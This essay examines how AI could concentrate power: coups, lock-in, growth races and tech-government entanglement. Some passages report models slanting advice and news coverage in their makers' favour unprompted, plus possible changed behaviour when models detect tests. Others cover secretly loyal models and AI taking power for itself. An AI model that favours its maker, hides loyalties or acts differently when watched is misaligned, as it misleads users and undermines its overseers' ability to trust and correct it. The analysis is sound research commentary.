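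The effect was also fairly easy to reduce. When So and Imas added an instruction saying that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice, the effect fell by 81 percent, from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to consider all stakeholders made almost no difference. A company can therefore correct much of this bias if it knows what to look for and wants to correct it, but the person who writes the instructions may be the one who gets the bonus.

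In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models favour the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss the stories, using 25 forms of question. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. They also corrected for some stories being worse than others and some models giving more favourable answers in general.

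Finke and Casper found that models from four companies discussed their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. On a scale where 1 would mean always favourable to the maker and always unfavourable to everyone else, the bias was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no clear bias in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

One of the more extreme answers came from xAI's Grok 4.3, after it read that an earlier version of Grok had looked up Musk's own posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When a user asked how to change their behaviour towards xAI as a result, Grok replied "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency and speed.

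Nobody knows what causes the bias. A company may have introduced it deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from training material that was favourable to the company. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model might develop the bias by itself to protect its own position. Only a bias the company chose would come close to the kind of loyalty that Forethought fears. At all four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest model showed the least. That may be real progress, but newer models are also better at recognising tests and may behave differently during them.

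Both results are far from a coup. Recommending a smaller research budget and describing a company's scandal kindly are legal, and neither experiment tested whether a model would obey the people in charge of it over the law. Neither used a model with a deliberately built-in loyalty. But the results do make one part of the theory more plausible, because the models favoured the people and companies in charge of them without being told to, and a user reading one answer at a time would have had little chance of noticing.

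### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wants developers to publish rules for how their models behave and to train the models to follow them. The rules would require a model to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or build a secret loyalty into an AI model. Some developers already publish related rules. Anthropic tells its models not to help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says that models shouldn't erode civic participation.

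*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) measured how 24 American and Chinese models respond to people who want more power. In 192 of the requests, the user asks for help taking power from someone else. The models refused 23.6 percent of these on average. They refused 13.8 percent when the loser would be one person and 41.3 percent when it would be a whole society, so they seem to treat larger seizures of power as more serious.

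These figures don't measure how well models would resist a coup. The requests mention no illegal methods, and refusing isn't always right, because people can take power from others legitimately by winning an election or a promotion. But the variation between models is still a concern, because a plotter could choose a compliant one. Across all the kinds of request that Martorell and colleagues tried, models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 percent. Companies also give some employees versions with few restrictions, so the people best placed to stage a coup may never be refused.

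Independent auditors would therefore also check important models for secret loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne consider today's auditing methods significantly underdeveloped, so an audit that found nothing would offer limited reassurance.

Shared access is meant to keep any one person from gaining a great advantage. Forethought proposes giving the public access to most AI abilities, including political strategy. Hacking tools would go first to defenders, and several government bodies would supervise military research. If a model is too dangerous to release, board members, auditors, employees and legislators from all the main parties should still be able to use it or see how others use it. Wider access increases the risk that a criminal or foreign spy gets a dangerous capability, but Forethought accepts some of that risk because it thinks one person having sole access is the worst case. Expanding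 access from one person to a few dozen trusted people probably removes most of the coup risk while weakening security only modestly, unlike publishing everything.

Forethought proposes that governments buy critical systems, above all weapons, from several suppliers. Buying robots from two manufacturers isn't enough if both use the same AI model to design or control them, since both fleets could then share a hidden loyalty or a security flaw. Forethought also wants armies to divide command, so that a general could direct large numbers of machines only through junior officers who each control a few, or only with several people's approval. If these measures failed, a simple off-switch separate from the AI would help. More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens at home.

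Divided command is the most attractive of these ideas because it is designed to restore some of the human refusals that automation removes. But it would also slow an army down, and a government that fears losing a war will be tempted to drop it. Using several suppliers also costs more money. The Space Force pays extra to keep SpaceX's competitors in business, while the Army has moved toward a single supplier, Palantir, for data software.

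### The main objections

An AI system able to replace an army might not obey the person who ordered the coup. Many researchers worry more about AI seizing power for itself than about people using it to do so. Forethought replies that there is a risk of a coup either way. If developers learn to make AI reliably obedient, a plotter can use it to take power. If they fail but don't realise it, a plotter may still attempt a coup, succeed, and then lose power to the AI. Only obviously unreliable AI would deter a plotter.

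This reply is correct but incomplete, because the two dangers can call for different remedies. Checking models for hidden aims helps with both. Merging the leading companies into one well-guarded project could reduce reckless competition and make models harder to steal, but it would also create the exclusive access that someone plotting to seize power needs. An AI soldier that refuses illegal orders has to decide for itself what is illegal, which is an uncomfortable power to give a machine whose aims nobody can fully check. Whether people want AI to be able to refuse orders will depend on whether they fear AI or presidents more.

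It is also unclear who would enforce the safeguards, since many of them depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. For example, the chief executive hires the auditors, and the president appoints the officials who write the rules for buying weapons. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the protections, but gives several reasons to think they would still help.

Some protections can't be changed without another party's consent, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government couldn't rewrite the company's terms by itself, but it could punish the company and buy from competitors with looser ones. Contract terms are therefore a strong protection only if all the leading suppliers insist on much the same limits.

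Forethought's best reply is that many people who would take an easy chance at power would never work for years to create one. A president who had to replace the auditors, change the army's command system and bring several suppliers under his control would have many more occasions to give up or get caught than one whose robots already obeyed him. So safeguards that a leader could in principle remove may still stop most attempts.

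Its remaining argument is that even powerful people should want these protections, because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That is less persuasive now that the heads of the leading AI companies and the president know they would be the ones in that position. They might still agree to restraints because they fear one another.

A more basic objection is that a great concentration of power doesn't have to end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Forethought does this better than most warnings about powerful companies, because it identifies people's ability to refuse as the means of correction and explains how AI could remove it. If AI did, the new ruler might be very hard to dislodge.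 But Forethought's evidence consists of historical comparisons and invented scenarios, which can show that an AI-enabled coup is possible but don't justify calling the risk "alarmingly high", as it does. Justifying that would require some idea of how soon AI could replace soldiers and officials, and of whether one developer will get far ahead of the rest.

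## Whether concentrated power could become permanent

Bad governments have usually ended because rulers died, armies changed sides or neighbours invaded, and the survivors then had another chance at a better government. Some writers fear that advanced AI could let one small group rule indefinitely, and they therefore rank concentrated power among the technology's worst dangers. Such rule would harm every later generation as well as the people alive when it began.

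*Extreme power concentration*, first published in April 2025 by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes this case at length. Its author, Rose Hadshar, also co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. She worries about tyranny, partly because people willing to seize power may well be cruel, and partly because a ruler who can't lose power has no need to keep promises. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. But she thinks even a kind ruler could do lasting damage. The Romans saw little wrong with slavery, and a Roman government with permanent power might never have changed its mind.

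Rule by such a group could be a catastrophe without being strictly permanent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) judge a development by how much it changes the expected value of the future. By that standard, a stable world dictatorship is a grave loss even if a successful revolt is possible but very unlikely.

Hadshar also lists arguments that concentrated power could have benefits. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and a single world power would have no great-power wars to fight. AI might make everyone rich, including people with no political influence. A ruler who was certain to stay in power would have no practical reason to torture dissidents. She doesn't find these arguments compelling. The one about dissidents is especially doubtful, because repression would help a ruler become that secure in the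 first place.

### Elections that decide very little

Coups are only one of the routes to extreme concentration of power that Hadshar describes. A group could also become rich enough to buy or ignore existing institutions, or it could interfere with what people know so that they don't notice in time to resist. She expects a mixture, in which wealth buys political influence, control of a government brings more wealth, and a confused public can't organise against either.

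In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a future United States in which nobody has a job and everyone lives on what the state provides. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with help from big technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates who approve of the companies. The candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and don't complain. A handful of owners decide foreign policy, investment and what people read and hear.

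The most important step in this scenario, which involves no coup and possibly no crime, is the corruption of advice. Hadshar illustrates it with an invented company, Apex AI. A president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor. The government's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger is good for the country.

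Hadshar calls interference with knowledge the least studied of her routes, and there is little sign of it working yet. Finke and Casper found that some models described their makers' scandals too kindly, but the effect was small. Voters in the midterm exit poll were still pessimistic about AI after years of companies promoting it. Hadshar's argument depends on AI that can do most or all human work. She says that if AI never improved beyond its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the range seen in history.

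Workers earn about half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, and Hadshar thinks a similar share might eventually go to whoever owns such AI. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6 percent of world output, and SpaceX's 2025 revenue was equal to about 0.02 percent. Such AI would also make it easier to turn money into power. Today, a billionaire who wants something done has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it. With capable enough AI, he could buy more computers and run more copies of the AI.

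### When a state stops needing its citizens

Governments have selfish reasons to look after their people. Healthy, educated workers pay more tax, and badly treated ones go on strike or rebel. Two works from 2025 are about what happens when AI removes these reasons.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run. If firms replaced most of their workers with AI, people would have less to spend, so firms would have less reason to make what people want. The government would collect more of its revenue from AI companies and listen to them more closely, including when writing laws that could protect workers. Each change would make the next one easier, and nobody would have to plan any of it. In this account, even the owners of AI may eventually lose control to the systems they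 rely on, so the danger only partly overlaps with the one Hadshar describes.

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is more about the choices of powerful people. Like Forethought, Drago and Laine compare AI revenue to oil revenue. They argue that whoever controls AI revenue will lose the incentive to invest in schools, health and everything else that makes workers productive. They want developers to build AI that makes ordinary workers more valuable and to spread it widely.

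This argument has some historical support. Acemoglu and Robinson proposed in 2000 that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution, and because people wouldn't have believed a promise of concessions that could later be withdrawn. If machines did the work and provided security, elites would have little reason to fear strikes or riots.

But pensioners don't fit the theory well. They supply very little labour, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway already had a strong democracy and civil service when it discovered oil in 1969, and it has kept both. Political scientists also still disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

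Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners are safe because soldiers, officials and taxpayers still enforce the rules that protect them, and that a country of only pensioners has never existed. Both points are true, and the second makes the argument hard to confirm or refute. The Norwegian case suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives. The speed of automation also matters, because voters could use their jobs and some bargaining power, while they still have them, to secure a claim on AI's profits.

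### How regimes end, and what AI might change

Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as the rule of one group, becomes practically impossible to reverse. For AI to lock in a regime, it would have to prevent the usual ways that regimes end.

| How it ends | Example | What AI might change | What could still go wrong for the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Franco's death in 1975 opened the way to democracy in Spain | AI systems could keep applying his instructions | Someone with access changes the instructions |
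| A successor has other aims | Deng Xiaoping reversed much of Mao's economic policy | The original system could choose or replace successors | The old aims give no clear answer to new problems |
| Revolt | Romanian soldiers joined the crowds in 1989 | Machines could replace soldiers and strikers | Sabotage, or a fault that affects every machine |
| Defeat in war | Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979 | A single world power would have no foreign enemy | A rival survives, perhaps with nuclear weapons |
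| Economic failure | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 | Production would no longer need willing workers | Nobody can tell the ruler that a policy is failing |

Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. Policy often does change after a ruler's death, as it did after Mao's. So a ruler who did not die might make a regime only slightly more likely to survive but much less likely to change its aims.

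Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how the freezing could work in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. In outline:

1. The founders record their aims in an AI system that can apply them to new cases much as the founders would.
2. They store many copies in different places. If one copy becomes corrupted, the others show where the errors are.
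3. Working systems learn on the job and may change. The institution checks them against the stored originals and replaces any that have drifted.
4. The institution has enough force to stop anyone from destroying it.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The claim is about technical possibility and assumes that developers have learned to make AI reliably do what they intend, which they can't do today.

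MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the idea to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy a text exactly. But institutions also depend on the people who interpret the text. Under the same words of the Fourteenth Amendment, the US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and forbade it in schools in 1954, after its judges had changed. An AI snapshot would preserve the interpreter along with the text, which no earlier regime could do.

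An AI system that is never changed becomes outdated, so a country with capable rivals would have to keep upgrading its AI. The old aims could be lost in any upgrade, or someone could secretly add new ones. A world government would have no such rivals, so it could leave its AI unchanged. Lock-in is therefore much more plausible for a single world power than for one dictatorship among several states.

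Even a small yearly risk of collapse makes a regime unlikely to be permanent. Suppose a regime has a 1 percent chance of ending in any year. Its chance of lasting a century is 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰), and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 0.004 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.2 percent, the chance of lasting a thousand years would rise to about 13.5 percent. That is thousands of times higher, but the regime would still probably fall before then. To last for millions of years, it would have to reduce nearly every risk to almost nothing, including risks its founders did not foresee.

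### How a small lead could grow

A regime is unlikely to rule the world unless it first gets far ahead of everyone else, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a modest lead might be enough if AI changes the way economies grow.

In ordinary exponential growth, a lead stays the same in percentage terms. If two economies grow at 3 percent a year and one is a year ahead, it is 3 percent larger now and will still be 3 percent larger in a century.

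AI might make the growth rate itself rise. More output would pay for more chips and robots, which would do more research and build more factories, and these would raise output faster still. In a simple version, the amount an economy adds each year is proportional to the square of its output, so an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate:

- dY/dt = kY²
- Y = 1 / (k(T − t))

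Here Y is output, t is the date, k is a constant and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. Now put two economies on this curve, one of them a year ahead. If the laggard has τ years left until its own curve runs to infinity, the leader has τ − 1, and the leader's output divided by the laggard's is τ/(τ − 1):

- With 10 years left, the ratio is 10/9, or 1.11.
- With 2 years left, it is 2/1, or 2.
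- With 1.1 years left, it is 1.1/0.1, or 11.

The leader reached each point on the curve a year before the laggard without doing anything cleverer, and that one-year lead made more and more difference over time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's own example uses a different curve, e raised to the power t², which rises ever faster but never becomes infinite. On that curve, a lead of one unit of time makes the leader about 20 times larger when t is 1 and about 150 times larger when t is 2. The units are arbitrary, so these figures are an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast.

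The result depends on strong assumptions. It requires that the laggard can't copy, buy or steal the leader's technology, that the two don't trade (trade would let the laggard share in the leader's growth), and that no shortage of energy, materials or time slows either of them. In the square-of-output version, with only two economies, the leader would not hold 99 percent of output until less than four days before its output became infinite, and by then the formula no longer describes a real economy.

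Hadshar adds that a country or company would probably have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It would also have to give up the gains from trade and keep its own people from leaking technology. Its leaders would set a precedent that a faction inside the country could later follow against them. She still thinks an actor could succeed with exclusive access to the best technology and a very determined plan.

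### How long AI leads last today

AI models now hold the lead only briefly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

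These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model sometimes replaces its own record-holder, as when OpenAI's o1 took over from o1-mini in Epoch AI's list. A company's lead can therefore last longer than seven weeks. But the leads are also narrow. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is roughly seven weeks of progress, and the scores are uncertain by more than two points.

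Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability is six to seven months. The gap between countries is larger and more stable. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

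The growth formula shows roughly how much the length of a lead matters. This table treats a lead in AI as a lead in output, though the two are not currently the same.

| Lead | Ratio with 10 years left | With 2 years left | With 1.1 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.11 | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| Seven months | 1.06 | 1.41 | 2.13 |
| Four months | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| Seven weeks | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.14 |

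If leads stay as short as they are today, the second company or country would remain fairly close behind until almost the end. Today's short leads are good evidence that no developer is already pulling away, but weaker evidence against the future that worries Hadshar. Companies can keep their best models private, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos, and an index of models that outsiders can test would miss a private lead. The short leads also come from a period when people still did much of the research. If one company automated that work first, the gap could widen quickly.

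Access to AI labour also depends on having chips to run the models. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times the chips, that company is more powerful because it can run ten times as many copies. Releasing a model's weights gives more people access to the model but doesn't change who has the chips.

The index has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is very fast but slower than in 2023. Neither series has so far shown the accelerating growth that the calculation depends on. But the index has no fixed relationship to economic output, so growth could still be accelerating elsewhere even while the index rises steadily.

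### Copper, rivals and the missing step

MacAskill and Moorhouse think an industrial boom could expand production a great deal before it reached a physical limit. They imagine a $100,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and works about five times the hours. It earns $250,000 a year, costs $25,000 to run, and pays for itself in under six months. If its owner spends the earnings on more robots, the number could double about twice a year. The first robots could earn that much, but as millions of them came onto the market, the price of their work would fall, and so would the return.

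Materials are a further constraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that solar panels on about 2 percent of the oceans could raise the world's energy use a hundredfold, but would need 20 billion tons of copper. Known and suspected resources, including reserves, total about 6.6 billion tons. The two expect better mining and substitutes to close the gap, as has generally happened with scarce minerals before. But opening a mine takes years, and a lead measured in months could disappear before the copper is available. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI complain more broadly that many predictions of this kind rely on AI becoming more capable and never seriously analyse how hard the technology is to build.

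A leader could look for resources in space, where Hadshar thinks whoever arrives first might be able to keep what it claims. Far more energy is available there, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Hadshar is unsure whether arriving first would be an advantage, because a later arrival might have faster spacecraft.

Rival states are probably a bigger obstacle to a permanent world government than copper, though rivalry also makes war more likely. A government that saw another country about to become unbeatable would have strong reasons to steal its models, sabotage its data centres or threaten war while it still could. A larger economy also doesn't guarantee control. North Korea's output is far below 1 percent of America's, but its nuclear weapons still deter an invasion. AI could change this if it produced an effective missile defence, but trying to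 build one might provoke an attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse list both dangers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 paper on how predicted catastrophes would have to unfold, describes permanent disempowerment as a sequence in which important decisions pass to AI systems, people lose meaningful influence, and then the realistic ways of regaining it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegating decisions is not enough to show permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper defines disempowerment as a loss for humanity as a whole, so it is unclear whether rule by a few humans would qualify.

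This exposes a gap in Hadshar's scenario. She explains well how voters could lose influence while elections continue, but those voters might use the elections to regain it. She can rule that out only if AI advice is so persuasive, and so uniformly biased, that a majority never wants to. Nobody has shown that this is possible. However, a government that waited for conclusive evidence would get it only after people had lost the ability to act on it.

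### Published probabilities

Hadshar gives no probability for extreme concentration of power, saying only that it is high enough to be very concerning. She cites estimates for some of the contributing factors. In a large survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year difference suggests that the answers are sensitive to wording. The median respondent also gave a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

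MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey in which just over half of more than 2,500 AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question was about AI escaping everyone's control, so the answers don't measure the risk of a dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly.

In a simulation from *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. The equations already assume that each loss of human capacity leads to the next, so the results aren't evidence about when, or whether, this would happen.

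The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from the economist Bryan Caplan, who in 2008 gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He was guessing from the history of the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China, whose main weakness, he thought, was changes of leader. He considered surveillance, longer lifespans and genetic screening for obedience, but he made his guess before anyone had a working model of an AI that could serve as a loyal official.

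## What the six cases share and where they differ

The six cases have already happened, while forecasts of permanent rule are about AI that nobody has built. The table compares the cases under the four questions posed at the start. Próspera and Starbase have separate rows because Starbase, a Texas city, has far fewer powers than Próspera, a Honduran zone.

| Case | Public function in private hands | Could the state replace or overrule it? | Who checked it | What has been reversed |
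|---|---|---|---|---|
| Próspera | Local civil law, courts and taxes | Yes on paper, but it faces a $10.7 billion claim | Honduras's Congress and Supreme Court | The legal basis, though the zone still operates |
| Starbase | Zoning, permits and a local property tax | Yes, by an ordinary Texas statute | State and federal law | Nothing |
| DOGE | Access to payment, staff and benefit systems, and much of the choice of what to cut | Yes, at any time | Courts for a few weeks, auditors afterwards | The central office and some dismissals, but not the closure of USAID |
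| Palantir | The software that joins agencies' records | Yes, over several years and at high cost | Lawsuits and one Army official | Very little |
| SpaceX | Crew flights, most launches, some wartime communications | Partly for launches, not yet for crews | Contracts, regulators and subsidised competitors | Musk's sole say over Starlink in Ukraine |
| Anthropic | None; it set two limits on its product | Yes, within about six months | The president and other suppliers | One of the two designations against it |
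| Campaign money | None directly | Yes, officials can refuse donors | Voters, the Senate and opposing donors | The proposed ban on state AI laws failed, but Trump's order against them stands |

Próspera and DOGE come closest to private people exercising government authority. Palantir and SpaceX mostly provide services under officials' direction, although Musk's decisions over Ukraine went beyond that. Anthropic took over no government functions, and the donors paid for a better chance of influencing whoever writes the rules. The cases need different remedies, since a campaign finance law would not fix the shortage of crew capsules, so describing them as one merger of technology and the state isn't very useful.

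The legal right to end an arrangement also doesn't mean that a government can easily undo its effects. Trump could have closed DOGE by signing an order, but no president can restore USAID that way.

### Five sources of power

Holding government office produced the fastest results. Musk helped shrink the federal workforce by roughly a tenth in a year, which no donor or contractor could have done. But his position was also the shortest-lived, ending after about four months, because it depended on the president's approval.

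Data gives power mainly to whoever is allowed to act on it. Palantir can't use ICE's files to arrest anyone, but it gains a customer that would struggle to leave. DOGE's staff had more direct power because they could copy the records themselves.

Power from infrastructure lasts longer because a competitor needs years to build another rocket or satellite network. But an owner can rarely threaten openly to withhold it, as Musk showed when he quickly withdrew his threat over the Dragon capsule.

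The effect of a company's refusal to supply the government depends mainly on how long another supplier would need to take over the work, so a refusal by SpaceX would matter far more than Anthropic's did.

Money did better in California's ballot measures than in the competitive races for Congress.

Musk is the only one of these leaders who has had all five to some degree. When he quarrelled with Trump, he no longer held government office, and his money didn't stop the tax bill he was attacking. He kept most of his contracts because the government couldn't do without them.

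### How quickly the checks worked

| Check | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Trump orders agencies to drop Claude | One day after Anthropic's public refusal |
| OpenAI agrees to supply the Pentagon instead | One day |
| A district court suspends the orders against Anthropic | 17 days after the lawsuit |
| A district court blocks DOGE from Social Security records | About a month after the lawsuit |
| The Senate removes the ban on state AI laws | Under two months after the House vote |
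| The government admits that DOGE staff mishandled data | Ten months |
| GAO audits DOGE's claimed savings | More than a year |
| Voters change control of Congress | Two years after Trump's election |
| Honduras's Supreme Court strikes down the second zone law | 11 years |
| NASA gets a second American capsule for routine crew flights | 12 years so far |

The two fastest checks restrained a company, and neither required proof. Most of the slower checks restrained a government, and some didn't last. For example, the Supreme Court restored DOGE's access to Social Security records 11 weeks after the first order blocking it. Auditors gave the public some of its most reliable facts about DOGE, but only after its central office had closed.

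Because of this imbalance, a chief executive who expects to win in court eventually can still decide that the company will lose less by pleasing the president now.

### Firms in control of the state

*AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (spiked, 2026) contains the boldest version of the capture argument. In it, the columnist Joel Kotkin writes that the biggest technology companies are "far more powerful" than Trump or any state except China, and compares them to the barons who confronted King John. Part of his evidence is that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. Such comparisons usually set a company's share value, which reflects all its expected future profits, against one year of a country's output, so they greatly exaggerate the company's relative size. A high share value also doesn't give a company state powers such as policing and courts.

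*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that machine learning began in publicly funded universities, but that by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford researchers tracked. A government that can't build such models has to buy them from companies.

*Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (Naudé, 2025) tries to show the political effect by looking at the ten countries with the most billionaires. It finds that their democracy scores fell over the past decade as the number of billionaires rose. Germany and Canada stayed stable, which Naudé suggests is because their fortunes come more from industry, finance and retail than from digital technology. This evidence is weak because ten countries is a very small sample, and any two trends that move in opposite directions over the same years will correlate strongly. Hong Kong's score collapsed because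 of Beijing's crackdown, and Russia's fortunes come largely from oil and metals, so neither fits an explanation based on technology billionaires.

Nvidia lobbied for something more specific, permission to sell chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke to officials several times a day, and that the company got its way despite national security concerns. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance* reports that he also phoned the official in charge of export controls to ask about an investigation into Megaspeed, a company suspected of smuggling AI chips. An ordinary business under investigation could not expect such access.

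Capture explains these sales fairly well, as it does David Sacks writing AI policy while he still held AI investments. It can't easily explain the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against what much of the industry wanted, the government's decision to take something from Nvidia in return, or how the government nearly barred one of the leading AI companies from all business with military contractors.

### The president in control of the firms

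The opposite view is that the firms are the weaker side. The president controls export licences, tariffs, contracts and investigations. Every large technology company needs a favourable decision on at least one of these, and he can refuse it much faster than a court can review the refusal. On this view, a gift to him is more like an insurance premium than a bribe. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that a government which regulates companies, buys from them and now owns shares in them is a referee with "a personal stake in the teams".

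His institute counts 41 companies in which the government has taken a stake during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* gives 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion. Fortune (2026) found that some deals are signed agreements and others are closer to outlines, which may be why the counts differ. By June 2026, about 95 percent of the money had gone to chipmakers and critical minerals. WTOP's *Uncle Sam Is Buying Stocks. Should Investors Follow?* (2026) notes that Trump hasn't clearly explained why some companies get such deals and others don't.

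Intel is the largest. In August 2025 Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take about 10 percent of the company, and said he had suggested the idea to Tan. The government paid $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it hadn't yet paid out. By July 2026 the shares were worth about $42 billion, a large gain for taxpayers, and the stake doesn't include a board seat. But Tan was in no position to bargain, because Trump had just told him to resign.

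Supporters say the stakes secure supplies of chips and minerals and give the public a share of the profits. Congress accepted similar reasoning in 2008, when it authorised the bank rescue and created an inspector general to oversee it. It has approved nothing comparable for the current stakes. Of the agencies involved, only the government's development bank has clear authority to own shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*.

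The revenue share on chip exports is more unusual. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China on condition that the government got 15 percent of the revenue, and in December he set the share at 25 percent for the more advanced H200. Jensen Huang told lawmakers that Trump had at first wanted 50 percent of Nvidia's China chip sales, according to The Information's *Huang Says Trump Asked for 50% of Nvidia China Chip Sales*.

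Dong (2026) argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the arrangement is unlawful because the law on export licences bans any fee for them, only Congress can create a tax, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter testified that he had warned Nvidia there was no legal way simply to hand over profits (*Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, The New Republic).

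The administration now collects the money as a tariff on imports:

1. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. The chips travel to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them.
3. The government charges 25 percent when they enter, but exempts chips for American data centres.
4. The remaining chips go on to China.

According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, a tariff should face fewer legal problems. But Dong argues that the government has only changed where it collects the fee. She thinks rival chipmakers, cloud companies and some states could sue. Nvidia is unlikely to, since it called the tariff "a thoughtful balance that is great for America" (Jacobs, *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*).

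The deal between Nvidia's lobbyists and the president has brought in little money so far, and Beijing has prevented either side from gaining much by it. Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20 sales under the August licences, and 15 percent of that is $9 million. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official called H200 exports to China trivial (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Exports were this low largely because China restricted the purchases.

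On 1 December 2026 Huang told lawmakers that the White House had asked for Nvidia's $25 million gift to Trump's ballroom. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026) dates the pledge to October 2025, after the H20 licences and before the H200 decision, and notes that no public evidence shows an exchange. Meeks says Huang testified that Trump had asked personally (The Standard's *Nvidia's Huang said Trump solicited donation for ballroom*). A company with licence applications pending can hardly treat such a request as optional. Trump later "made the deal" to restore Huang as chief executive (Occhino, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*).

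Presidential control explains Intel, the ballroom and the campaign against Anthropic better than corporate capture does. But it doesn't explain how SpaceX kept its contracts after Trump threatened them, or how Anthropic raised a record sum from investors after defying him. And much of what Trump has given the industry, such as light AI regulation, is what many of its leaders already wanted.

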